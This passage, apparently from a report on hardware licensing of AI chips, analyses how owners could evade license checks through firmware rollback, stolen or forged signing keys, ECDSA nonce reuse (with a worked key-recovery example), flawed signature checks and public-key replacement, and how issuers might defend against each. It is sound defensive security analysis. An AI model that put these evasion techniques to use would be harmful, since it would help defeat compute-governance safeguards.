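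These rates probably don't carry over directly to AI chips, because one manufacturer controls most of an AI chip's firmware, while a phone combines software from several companies. But the manufacturer still has to remember to raise the minimum version, and customers rarely notice if it doesn't. Samsung seems to have improved, since it regularly increases the counter on its newer models. It told Busch and colleagues that it couldn't add the protection to the older phones they had reported because the change was too large.

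*Not To Be Trusted*, a later conference talk from the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), still describes missing rollback protection for trusted applications as a widespread problem on Android. The talk demonstrates attacks but includes no new survey, so it doesn't show whether the share of vulnerable phones has changed.

Google took a simpler approach on the Pixel 6 and later phones. It put the trusted applications inside the signed firmware image and stopped the phone from loading them separately. An AI chip maker could do the same with its license checker, which would leave only one version number to protect.

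### What NVIDIA documents for its data-center chips

NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for one version of the H100 describes a device called the CEC, which checks the GPU's firmware before letting it start, provides rollback protection and can revoke signing keys. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, adds that the GPU's own start-up code also authenticates the first firmware it loads, and that the CEC may not be present on every board.

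If only the CEC enforces the minimum firmware version, an owner might be able to replace it with one from a board that had never been updated. Swapping it would take work on each board, but much less skill than altering the GPU itself.

NVIDIA lets owners reinstall some older versions. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* explains how to do so on the DGX H100, a server with eight of these GPUs, and the *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still listed the procedure in July 2026. Rollback protection allows owners to switch between releases that have the same security version number. An issuer therefore can't assume that a chip with a newer version installed can't go back to an older one.

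Other changes go only one way. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of NVIDIA's security features that once they install version 1.8.0 of the firmware for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, returning to 1.7.1 or earlier is not supported. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware blocks the older version, or only that NVIDIA won't help with it. For the newer DGX B200 server, NVIDIA's *Known Issues* reports that owners can't roll back the firmware on the retimer, a part that cleans up signals between chips, after installing a 2026 release. They also have to update all the firmware on the GPU tray together, which makes them less likely to mix old and new versions by accident.

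*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software rollback among the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to resist. This mode protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. A customer who sees outdated firmware can decline to send the data, which protects it even if the GPU still runs. A license issuer can likewise refuse to sign a license for a chip with outdated firmware, but a chip running firmware from before the licensing scheme doesn't need a signed license.

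Some older NVIDIA chips might also support a minimum firmware version, since NVIDIA added firmware revocation in the two generations before Hopper. The details are hard to confirm from outside the company. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes the lack of public specifications and pieces together the design from scattered sources. Before relying on these chips, an issuer would have to ask NVIDIA how many more times the fuses allow the minimum to be raised, and whether an update can raise it after sale.

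### Chips already sold

The factory can install the licensing firmware on new chips and raise their minimum firmware version before shipping them. Chips already sold are the hardest case, because their owners already hold signed firmware that works without licenses. Someone has to install the new firmware on each of these chips and raise its minimum version, which an unwilling owner won't do.

In some chips, even a willing owner couldn't raise the minimum firmware version. At the factory, NVIDIA burns the fuses that protect its own firmware in its car computers, and software can't change them afterwards. If its data-center GPUs worked the same way, owners could install a licensing update but could always return to the older firmware. The H100's rollback protection might allow the minimum to be raised after deployment, but the product brief doesn't make this clear.

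If the chips allow it, the update should raise the minimum version the first time it runs. Otherwise an owner could install the new firmware, show it to an inspector and then return to the old one. The issuer would also want signed evidence of the new minimum, not just of the version running.

Petrie suggests three ways to get owners to install the update. A government could require the update by law. It could also make the update a condition for keeping a "presumption of approval", the favorable treatment that some buyers get when they apply for export permission. Or the manufacturer could make the update a condition of the warranty.

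The law would probably work on large companies within the government's reach, which have a lot to lose and can't easily hide a data center. It would be much less effective in a country that opposed the scheme. The promise of future purchases can motivate companies abroad, but only while they want more chips from the same supplier. A company that expected to be cut off soon, or had switched to another supplier, would have little reason to comply.

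The warranty is probably the weakest of the three incentives. If 5% of chips failed each year, a warranty would be worth roughly 5% of the purchase price per year while it lasted. An owner who feared losing the use of all their chips would give that up. None of these incentives would work on smugglers, who usually have no valid warranty and don't apply for export approval, so most of the GPUs already smuggled would stay outside the scheme.

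A fourth option is to make new software depend on new firmware. NVIDIA already does this for technical reasons. It requires version 1.8.0 of the Hopper firmware on most H100s that use one of its confidential computing modes. NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* describes a driver that won't start on certain Hopper GPUs with older firmware. Owners who wanted the latest features would have to update, but others could keep training models on their existing driver. This would gradually push ordinary companies to update, but it would put very little pressure on a secret project with its own engineers.

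The share of unlicensed chips would shrink with time. If sales doubled every year and every new chip needed licenses, then after one year the chips sold before the scheme began would make up half of all chips ever sold, after two years a quarter, and after three an eighth. But the number of old chips would fall only as they broke or became too slow to be worth running. An issuer who wants licensing to cover most chips by a certain date therefore gains a lot by requiring licenses on new chips early, even if the first firmware version is imperfect.

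### Approving each installation

Apple's server must approve each installation of iPhone system software, so this method doesn't depend on a fixed supply of fuses. The phone sends the server a digest of each part of the software, its device ID and a new nonce. If Apple still allows that version, the server signs a response covering all three, which the phone needs to complete the installation. At later starts, the phone checks its software against the saved response, so it doesn't need a connection each time.

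Apple usually stops approving an old version within a few weeks of releasing a new one, and owners then can't reinstall it through the normal process. The device ID and nonce serve the same purposes as in a chip license. On early iPhones, owners saved approvals for old versions and used them after Apple stopped approving those versions, until Apple added a nonce in 2011.

An AI chip manufacturer could use the same system to withdraw a flawed version everywhere at once without burning any fuses. It could also make exceptions, such as letting one customer return to an older version for two weeks while engineers fix a fault. A data center with 10,000 chips and four updates a year would need 40,000 approvals a year, far fewer than the licenses it would need under Petrie's design. Staff at an isolated site could carry the requests out on a storage device.

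State rollback is still possible, because the chip's owner could restore the old firmware together with its genuine approval. To detect this, the chip must either keep a record of the latest approval in memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state, or request a new approval at every start. Each installation would change that record, so fuses would again limit the number of updates, while replay-protected memory would allow far more than any chip will need.

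Withdrawing approval also does not stop installed firmware from running. An AI chip that never updates could run its old version indefinitely, as a phone can. The manufacturer cannot add this system to chips it has already sold if their permanent start-up code accepts any signed firmware.

### Using licenses to force updates

Once a chip needs licenses, the issuer can use them to require firmware updates. Suppose release 7 fixes a flaw in release 6. The issuer adds a signed number, 7, to every new license. Before crediting any work, the firmware reads the chip's minimum release from the fuses and rejects the license if that minimum is below 7. An owner who wants to keep running the chip has to install release 7 and let the chip raise its minimum.

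In a design like Caliptra's, fuses burn only during start-up, before any updatable firmware runs, so the chip has to restart with release 7 before it loads the license. In Petrie's design, a restart also erases any remaining allowance, so a considerate issuer would let owners wait to restart until their current license is about to run out.

Updates could then spread quickly. If each license lasts 6.4 days and owners hold at most two per chip, every chip that depends on licenses would have to update or stop within 12.8 days of the issuer's deadline. With 30 days' notice to owners, the whole process would take about 43 days, less than half the average delay that Busch and colleagues found on phones. Stockpiling licenses would slow the process, because those signed earlier don't contain the new requirement.

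However, a forced update works only if the chip installs it before the owner exploits the flaw. An owner who has already used the flaw in release 6 to skip the license check can skip the new requirement too, and no longer needs anything from the issuer. The manufacturer should therefore keep the details of the flaw secret until the deadline has passed and the minimum has risen on all affected models.

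Even then, an attacker can compare releases 6 and 7 to see what changed, and a sudden increase in the required minimum suggests that the change is worth studying. The manufacturer could hide which increases are important by raising the minimum regularly, whether or not a release fixed anything serious. A 128-bit field would allow monthly increases for more than ten years.

Frequent forced updates burden honest owners, who have to test each release and can't return to the previous one if it causes trouble. If each update disabled one chip in 1,000, a site with 10,000 chips would lose 120 a year to monthly updates and 40 to quarterly ones. The issuer could apply each new requirement to 1% of chips first and wait a week before extending it to the rest. That would catch the worst faults, but most chips could still run the flawed older version for another week.

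## Keeping others from signing licenses

Replay, cloning and firmware downgrades all reuse something the issuer or the manufacturer signed. An attacker who can sign new licenses can include any device ID, any license number and the nonce the chip has just generated, so the forged license will pass every check described so far.

To forge a license, an attacker can steal the issuer's private key or calculate it from faulty signatures. They can also find a chip that checks signatures incorrectly, replace the public key that a chip trusts, or trick the issuer into signing the license. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), a proposal to govern AI agents through chip licenses, argues that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority.

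### A stolen key and a missing check

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into the email of 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, explains how the group did it.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft signs a token, a short message that identifies the user to the mail system. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own tokens. That key was meant only for consumer accounts and should not have opened a government mailbox. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list without adequately updating the token-checking software to distinguish between the two kinds of key. The mail system accepted the group's tokens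 because their signatures matched a key on the list.

The missing check would have done little harm if the theft had not given outsiders a key to sign with. It let them reach beyond the consumer accounts that the theft alone would have exposed.

A license issuer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it uses 100 keys, one for each batch of 10,000 chips, and puts all the public keys in every chip to simplify manufacturing. If the firmware accepts a license signed with any of those keys, a thief who steals one key can license all one million chips. Each chip therefore has to check that the license was signed with its own batch's key. It should also reject licenses signed with a key meant for another purpose, such as a test key from development.

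Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021. It was replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that old keys were still active. A license issuer would also be tempted to stop replacing keys, since a mistake could halt its customers' chips.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report, the company still didn't know how or when the group got the key. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, through a mail log available only with a more expensive subscription.

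The theft of a signing key would probably be harder for a license issuer to detect than it was for Microsoft. The forged tokens had to pass through Microsoft's servers, where logs could record their use. The owner of an AI chip loads a forged license on their own premises, and the issuer never sees it. A careful thief would keep requesting genuine licenses for some chips and run the rest on forged ones.

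### Protecting the issuer's key

A hardware security module (HSM) holds a private key and signs messages on request without releasing the key. This prevents a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to the HSM can still request signatures.

How much the intruder gains depends on the license design. With stored counters, the intruder can request years of licenses in advance. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 2.85 million licenses over five years, and a system that signs 10,000 a second could sign them all in under five minutes. With nonces, the intruder can get licenses only for nonces that chips have already generated. In either case, the issuer should set a per-chip license limit inside the HSM, where the intruder can't change it.

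If the only HSM fails and there is no copy of the key, the chips can never get another license. Petrie warns that an attacker could cause this deliberately and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives a thief another target.

Requiring a quorum of parties to sign each license reduces this conflict. Petrie suggests requiring, for example, two thirds of the approved regulators. If any two of three parties can sign a license, a thief has to steal keys from two of them, and licensing can continue if one party loses its key.

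The table assumes that each party has a 5% chance of having its key stolen over the life of the chips, that each is unavailable 1% of the time, and that these events are independent.

| Who must sign | Chance that a thief can sign | Time without new licenses |
|---|---|---|
| The only party | 5% | 88 hours a year |
| Any one of three | 14% | 30 seconds a year |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.6 hours a year |
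| All three | 0.01% | 260 hours a year |

Requiring signatures from two of three parties is better than relying on a single party on both measures. The advantage shrinks if all three use the same HSM model or software, since one flaw could then expose every key. A quorum also creates a political risk if the parties are three governments, because any two can shut down the third's chips by refusing to sign.

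The simplest way to enforce a quorum is for the chip to check two signatures. It must confirm that they come from different parties, or an owner could present one signature twice. Alternatively, the parties can use a threshold signature, where each holds a share of one private key and they jointly compute a single signature without assembling the key. The chip then needs only one public key and one check, but the joint computation is harder to implement safely.

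Petrie also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips. With 100 keys for a million chips, one stolen key works on only 1% of them, and permanently losing a key disables the same 1%. If the factory distributes the keys at random, a stolen key can license only about 100 of an owner's 10,000 chips, whereas it could license all 10,000 if they came from one batch. However, the issuer has to back up 100 keys and keep them in service, and separate keys add little protection against theft if they are all in the same HSM.

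Signing logs can help people notice a stolen signing key sooner, though they don't prevent the theft. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google records many of its tokens in a database, so it can recognize any it didn't issue. An offline chip can't consult a database, but an inspector can compare the chip's record with the issuer's log. If the issuer last signed license 57 for a chip and the chip's counter is at 61, someone else has signed licenses for it. The chip also has to cap the work each license allows, or a forger could replace license 57 with one for 100 times as much work without changing the count.

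The Board recommends logging all access to private keys and keeping the logs for at least two years after a key expires. The issuer also has to decide whether the HSM should keep signing when logging fails. If it stops, a full disk could halt licensing, but if it continues, an intruder can disable the log and then sign without leaving a record.

### Why the firmware key matters as much

In a firmware-based scheme, protecting the license key achieves little if someone steals the manufacturer's firmware key. The thief can sign firmware that never checks licenses, and secure boot will accept it. Rollback protection won't help, because the thief can give the firmware any security version number. A single signed file could unlock every chip of that model.

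An attacker may not need the key. Petrie points out that an employee of the manufacturer could put a backdoor in an official release or create a modified version. If the backdoor looked like an ordinary programming error, it might be hard to prove it was deliberate.

The firmware key is easier to guard than the license key because the manufacturer rarely uses it. An issuer that serves a million chips with Petrie's example licenses signs about 57 million licenses a year, so it has to automate signing. A manufacturer with quarterly releases signs about four firmware images a year for each model. It can keep the key in a room without a network connection and require several people to be present to use it. These precautions slow signing, which matters mainly when the manufacturer has to fix a serious flaw quickly.

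Those people can't read the firmware they are signing, however, because it is a long string of machine instructions. In a reproducible build, several teams compile the same source code separately, and the manufacturer signs the result only if their files are identical. This stops an engineer from slipping a change into the compiled file, although a flaw hidden in the source code could still get through.

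The chip could also require the issuer's signature on each firmware release. Petrie argues that manufacturers should probably not decide who gets licenses, because they have a conflict of interest. But a manufacturer that controls the firmware alone can overrule the issuer. Requiring signatures from both prevents this, although it delays urgent fixes when the issuer is slow.

Petrie's 2025 design mostly avoids the problem, because its circuits check licenses without relying on firmware.

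### How a repeated number reveals the key

Petrie's security blocks use a signature scheme called ECDSA, in which the signer picks a new secret number for every signature. If the signer uses the same number for two different licenses, anyone who has both can calculate the private key.

Pornin (2013), in *Deterministic Usage of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, gives the signing equation:

s = (h + x × r) ÷ k mod q

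Here h is a digest of the license, x is the private key and k is the secret number. The signer calculates r from k, and the signature consists of r and s. The number q is a large public prime, and "mod q" means taking the remainder after dividing by q. Dividing by k means finding the number that, when multiplied by k, leaves the same remainder as the number being divided.

An owner who has one license knows h, r and s. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, x and k. But if the issuer uses the same k for another license, r is also the same, and the owner has two equations:

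s₁ × k = h₁ + x × r

s₂ × k = h₂ + x × r

Subtracting the second from the first eliminates x:

k = (h₁ − h₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂)

The owner can then put k back into the first equation:

x = (s₁ × k − h₁) ÷ r

For a small example, let q be 19 and the private key be 12. The issuer uses k = 3 twice, which on a small textbook curve gives r = 10. The digests of the two licenses are 9 and 6.

1. For the first license, (9 + 12 × 10) ÷ 3 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 19. The signature is (10, 5).
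2. For the second, (6 + 12 × 10) ÷ 3 = 42, which leaves 4. The signature is (10, 4).
3. The owner sees that both signatures start with 10 and calculates k = (9 − 6) ÷ (5 − 4) = 3.
4. The owner then calculates x = (5 × 3 − 9) ÷ 10 = 6 ÷ 10. The answer is 12, because 12 × 10 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 19.

Real systems typically use numbers of about 256 bits, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

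Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, signing the console's software with a constant k instead of a new random one each time. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced that it had recovered a private key Sony used for those signatures. A license issuer with the same fault would be even more exposed, because every new license would give its customers another signature to compare.

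Pornin warns that attackers may be able to exploit even a slight bias in how the signer chooses the secret number k, even if k never repeats. His solution is deterministic signing, which calculates k from the private key and the license's digest. Different licenses then get different, unpredictable values of k. Signing the same license twice produces the same signature, which reveals nothing new. Chips need no changes because they check these signatures in the usual way.

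An issuer should use Pornin's method exactly instead of inventing its own. PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, long used a deterministic method that its developers designed before a standard existed. According to PuTTY's *Switch to RFC 6979 for DSA nonce generation*, that method compromised keys on one type of curve. The first nine bits of each 521-bit k were always zero. PuTTY has since adopted Pornin's method.

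Deterministic signing can still leak the key if a hardware error corrupts the calculation after the signer has chosen k. The issuer should therefore check every signature with its own public key before sending it. It can also compare each new r with all earlier ones, which would have caught Sony's fault at the second signature.

### Chips that check signatures wrongly

An attacker doesn't need the private key if the chip accepts a bad signature. In February 2025, Google and AMD disclosed such a flaw, called EntrySign, in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions.

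A signature normally covers a short digest of a file, so it must be infeasible to make another file with the same digest. According to the Google researchers quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), AMD computed the digest with a function designed for another purpose, which is secure only while its key stays secret. But every processor needed that key to check updates, and many generations shared the same one. The researchers could therefore make altered microcode that matched a genuine signature, and a new public key whose digest matched the stored digest of AMD's key.

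According to AMD, an attacker needs administrator access to exploit the flaw. The owner of an AI chip already has that access on the host computer.

The repair has been slow. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published 14 months after the disclosure, explains that a complete fix requires new start-up software from each computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk about writing custom microcode, Kollenda notes that researchers can still use unpatched machines for this work. Most owners will want the fix because the flaw threatens their own data, but an owner trying to avoid licenses would not.

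The server maker Supermicro has had repeated trouble with the firmware of its management controllers, small computers that let staff operate a server remotely. In January 2025, it disclosed a flaw that NVIDIA had found in the signature check. Each firmware file contained a table of the regions that its signature covered, and an attacker could manipulate the table to get altered firmware accepted (The Hacker News, 2025). Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, then found that Supermicro's fix was incomplete. In January 2026, Supermicro announced two more flaws in signature checks, which together affected more than 100 products. It knew of no malicious use.

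This kind of mistake is easier to make with a firmware file, which is large and varies in layout. A license has only a few fields, so the designer can fix their order and length and have the signature cover all of them. The chip then never has to rely on the license file to determine what to check.

If licenses are signed with ECDSA, the chip must reject any signature in which r or s is zero. Some versions of Java lacked this check until 2022 and accepted an all-zero signature for any message.

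Also, if (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, q − s). In the example above, an owner with the signature (10, 5) could replace it with (10, 14). This is harmless if the chip records license IDs, because the ID stays the same. But if the chip identified used licenses by a digest of the whole file, signature included, it would treat the altered file as new and credit the work twice.

Petrie's mixture of security blocks also helps here, as long as the different types use different signature algorithms.

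### Replacing the public key

Even a correct signature check is useless if the owner can swap the issuer's public key for their own.

The Hacker News reports that Supermicro's management controller reads the public key from a flash chip during updates. An AI chip couldn't safely do this without further protection, because its owner can rewrite external flash. Petrie prefers wiring the key into the circuit to writing it into fuses after manufacturing, when someone could enter the wrong key by accident or on purpose. But the issuer then can't change the key without changing the chip's design.

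A compromise is to store only a digest of the public key in fuses. The firmware supplies the full key, and the chip checks that it matches the digest. As EntrySign showed, the digest function has to be strong enough that nobody can make another key with the same digest.

Burning more fuses wouldn't help the owner. About half the bits in a 256-bit digest are ones, so about 128 of the fuses are already burned and can't be reset. A substitute key's digest would need ones in all those positions, which has a chance of about 1 in 2^128, or 1 in 3 × 10^38.

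Blank fuses are more dangerous because the owner could write the digest of their own key into a field that the factory left empty for a future key. The chip should accept a new key only with a signed message from the issuer, and it should halt if it finds no key. A development chip might instead accept any key when it finds none, for convenience, so the manufacturer has to make sure that this setting never reaches customers.

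### Deceiving the issuer

A smuggler may find it easier to lie to the issuer than to break these protections. They could apply through a front company or claim that the chips are in an approved country. The licenses would be genuine, so no signature check could detect the fraud. To catch it, the issuer needs inspections and its ledger of chips and owners.

Fraud does less lasting damage than a stolen key because the issuer can stop signing once it discovers the lie, and the chips then halt when their saved licenses run out. The smuggler also has to keep up the lie. If each monthly review independently had a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance of discovery would be 46% within a year and 71% within two. In practice, a lie that passes one review will probably pass the next similar one, so the issuer should vary its checks.

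An owner may also trick the issuer's software into signing a license. Suppose the issuer signs both licenses and receipts with the same key, and each receipt repeats text the owner supplied. The owner could submit text that a chip would read as a license for 10^18 cycles. To prevent this, every signed message should begin with a label giving its type, and the chip should reject any message with the wrong label.

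The issuer should also never sign a file that the customer prepared. If a request contained two device IDs, the issuer's software might check one while the chip read the other. The issuer should instead take the values it needs from the request, check them, and write the license itself.

A bribed employee could also approve chips that the issuer should refuse. To prevent this, the issuer can require a second person to approve each new device ID, which is registered only once per chip. Requiring a second approval for every renewal would be impractical with millions of licenses a year. The second approval at registration also limits the damage from a stolen customer password. The thief could request licenses for the customer's registered chips, but those licenses wouldn't work on any others.

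## Preparing to replace keys and signature algorithms

An owner can't replace a public key built into the chip's circuit, but neither can the issuer. If someone steals the matching private key, or finds a way to calculate it, every chip with that public key will accept forged licenses for the rest of its life.

The issuer has to plan for replacing keys and signature algorithms before production. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) suggests that buyers ask vendors how a device would change the algorithm it uses to verify firmware. If the change would require replacing the board, it is better for buyers to find out while they can still choose a different product.

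### Where to keep the issuer's key

Petrie's 2025 design stores its fixed key in mask ROM, whose contents are part of the pattern the factory prints on the silicon. This makes it hard to follow his advice to use separate keys for different batches. All chips printed from the same masks have the same ROM, so 100 batches would need 100 versions of at least one expensive mask. It would be cheaper to print all 100 keys on every chip and have the factory burn fuses that select one. Those fuses would need the same protection against further burning as a device ID.

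A chip could also have several fixed keys that the issuer uses in turn. Suppose the chip has four keys and three fuses, and accepts only licenses signed with the lowest-numbered key that no fuse has retired. To retire key 1, the issuer sends a message signed with key 2, whose private half it has kept offline until then. The chip checks the signature before burning the fuse, and this confirms that the chip can use key 2. Key 4 has no fuse, because retiring it would permanently stop the chip from running.

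Spare keys don't protect against a mathematical break of the signature algorithm if they all use that algorithm. At least one should use a different algorithm, and the chip must be built with the circuitry to verify that key's signatures.

The third option is to put the public key in signed firmware. The manufacturer can then replace the key, and usually the algorithm too, with an ordinary update. The update must remove the old key as well as add the new one. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge signatures under an old key, every device that still trusts that key is exposed, even if the device also trusts the replacement. The update must also raise the chip's minimum firmware version, or the owner could reinstall a release that accepts the old key.

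| Where the key is | Who can change it | How they could abuse that power |
|---|---|---|
| One key in the circuit | Nobody | They have no such power, but a stolen key works for the life of the chip |
| Several keys in the circuit | Whoever holds the next private key | Take over licensing from the current issuer, or use up the spare keys |
| Signed firmware | Whoever holds the firmware key | Put in a different issuer's key, or remove the license check |

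The abuse in the middle row matters most when different organizations hold the keys. If a national regulator held key 1 and an international agency held key 2, the agency could take control of every chip that received its retirement message. Requiring several parties to sign that message would make such a takeover harder.

Either kind of replacement requires someone to deliver a message or an update to the chip. An honest owner will deliver it, because the issuer can refuse to sign new licenses with the old key. But an owner who has the stolen key can keep forging licenses with it and never load the message that retires it.

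To limit the damage from a stolen key, the chip could retire keys automatically. For example, it could accept key 1 only for licenses 1 to 60, and key 2 only for 61 to 120. A thief who stole key 1 when a chip was at license 20 could then forge only 40 more licenses for it, which at 6.4 days each is 256 days of work instead of an unlimited amount. The issuer would have to change keys roughly once a year, even if nobody had stolen one.

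Signed firmware has the same weakness at a lower level, because the chip needs a fixed key to check the firmware. That key should use the most conservative algorithm available, since it may be impossible to replace.

### Elliptic curves and lattices in December 2026

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, whose security depends on a hard problem about elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so NIST has standardized post-quantum algorithms that are meant to resist such attacks. Its main post-quantum signature algorithm is ML-DSA, which relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. News about both kinds of cryptography came out around the start of December 2026, and it is easy to confuse the two.

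On 30 November, the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems of the type that ML-DSA relies on. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the algorithm would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take it far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The algorithm's advantage grows with the size of each component of the lattice, but stronger versions of ML-DSA add more components of the same size.

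CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum standards, using the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also said that the research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026).

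The unpublished discoveries are more worrying for ECDSA. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

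On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are not publishing their methods.

None of these statements names the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, because the NSA told operators to look for systems that use them but still allowed 384-bit curves and RSA, an older type of signature, as stopgaps. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified those alternatives. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, the most widely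 used of these curves in official standards, was broken. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken even when the attack still takes too much computing power to run.

The designer of a license scheme should assume that Valsorda is right. If an attacker can calculate a private key from a public key, the owner of an AI chip already has the public key they need, because it is on the chip. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for AI chips, because their owner may be a hostile state.

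An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, but a forged license is useless once the chip no longer accepts the key. The issuer therefore only has to retire ECDSA before an attack becomes practical.

That deadline could still be too early for chips that can't change algorithms. The NCSC wants the highest-priority systems to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. An AI chip sold in December 2026 and used for five years would run until the end of 2031. According to Soghoian, NIST will soon publish a faster schedule for withdrawing older algorithms. New chips therefore shouldn't depend on ECDSA alone. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* treats the ability to change algorithms as part of the move.

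### What post-quantum signatures cost

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than ECDSA signatures. The table includes two hash-based schemes, LMS and SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on that of a hash function. LMS, unlike SLH-DSA, requires the signer to record which one-time keys it has used. The last column assumes that each of a chip's 10,000 security blocks needs its own signature.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Signatures for 10,000 blocks |
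|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 0.64 MB |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 24 MB |
| ML-DSA, largest version | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 46 MB |
| LMS, about a million signatures per key | 56 bytes | 1,772 bytes | 18 MB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 79 MB |

One chip can easily receive 24 MB, but a site with 10,000 such chips would have to receive 242 GB at every renewal, compared with 6.4 GB for ECDSA. If the issuer signed one digest for each chip, as in the hash tree described earlier, the site would need only 24 MB of ML-DSA signatures.

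The time to check a signature is not a serious obstacle. An ordinary processor can check an ML-DSA signature about as fast as an ECDSA one. LMS requires about 4,000 digest calculations per check, but even a slow circuit that took 1,000 clock cycles per calculation could finish in about four milliseconds at 1 GHz.

Circuit size is more of a problem for ML-DSA. Its calculations use lists of 256 numbers of 23 bits each, or 5,888 bits per list. At six transistors per bit, storing one list takes about 35,000 transistors, nearly as many as Petrie's entire ECDSA block. A checker would probably need to hold at least two or three lists at once. If an ML-DSA block had 160,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 1.6 billion, or 2% of an H100, compared with 0.5% for ECDSA. A hash-based checker could be much smaller, because it mostly repeats one digest calculation and can process the signature piece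 by piece.

LMS is a poor choice for licenses, though. Reusing a one-time key for a different message can let an attacker forge signatures, so restoring an old backup of the signing system would be dangerous. The issuer would have the same rollback problem as a chip that loses its record of used licenses. One LMS key of this size could also sign only about a week's licenses for a million chips. LMS suits firmware better, since the manufacturer signs only a few files a year and can keep careful records. SLH-DSA is safer where such records might fail, and the size of its signatures hardly matters for a firmware file.

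An issuer could sign each license with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms. The ECDSA signature would add 64 bytes to each license. The chip must require both signatures to be valid, because a chip that accepted either one would be only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

Petrie's mixture of block types gives a similar benefit. If half the blocks on a chip used ECDSA and half used ML-DSA, the signatures would total about 12 MB.

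### Sharing a secret key with each block

Petrie also proposes blocks that don't use public-key signatures. The factory burns a random 256-bit key into each block and gives the issuer a copy. When the block generates a nonce, the issuer encrypts it with AES-256, a standard cipher, and sends back the result. The block does the same calculation and compares the results. A quantum computer would weaken AES-256 much less than ECDSA, and the December statements contain no claim that the secret discoveries affect it.

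The license also has to state how much work it permits. AES processes one 128-bit block at a time, so a 128-bit nonce leaves no room in the block for that amount. If the issuer sent the amount separately and unprotected, the owner could increase it. Either every license must permit the same amount, or the calculation has to cover a second block.

Petrie's estimate of the circuit's size is probably too low. He gives an area of 20 square micrometers on an older 40-nanometer manufacturing process, but that area fits only about 20 or 30 logic gates, and even the smallest AES circuits need a few thousand. If the true figure is 1,000 times larger, and a modern process fits about 17 times as many transistors into the same area, 10,000 of these circuits would occupy between 1% and 2% of an H100. That is still practical, but Petrie expected tens of thousands to fit in less than 1%.

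The main drawback is that the issuer must keep its copies of the keys secret. A list of keys for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would be 320 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. A thief who copied it could license every chip. The issuer could calculate all the keys from one master key instead of storing them, but then a thief would need only the master key. The issuer also can't replace a block's key after a theft unless the factory has left spare fuses. Petrie recommends giving each block on a chip a different key, so that an attacker who extracts one key can unlock only one block.

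### Revealing stored bits

Petrie's last alternative avoids cryptography entirely:

1. The factory burns 10,000 random bits into each block and gives the issuer a copy.
2. To request a license, the block randomly selects 50 of the 10,000 positions. This selection is its nonce.
3. The issuer sends the bits stored at those positions.
4. The block compares them with its own bits and adds a month's work if all 50 match.

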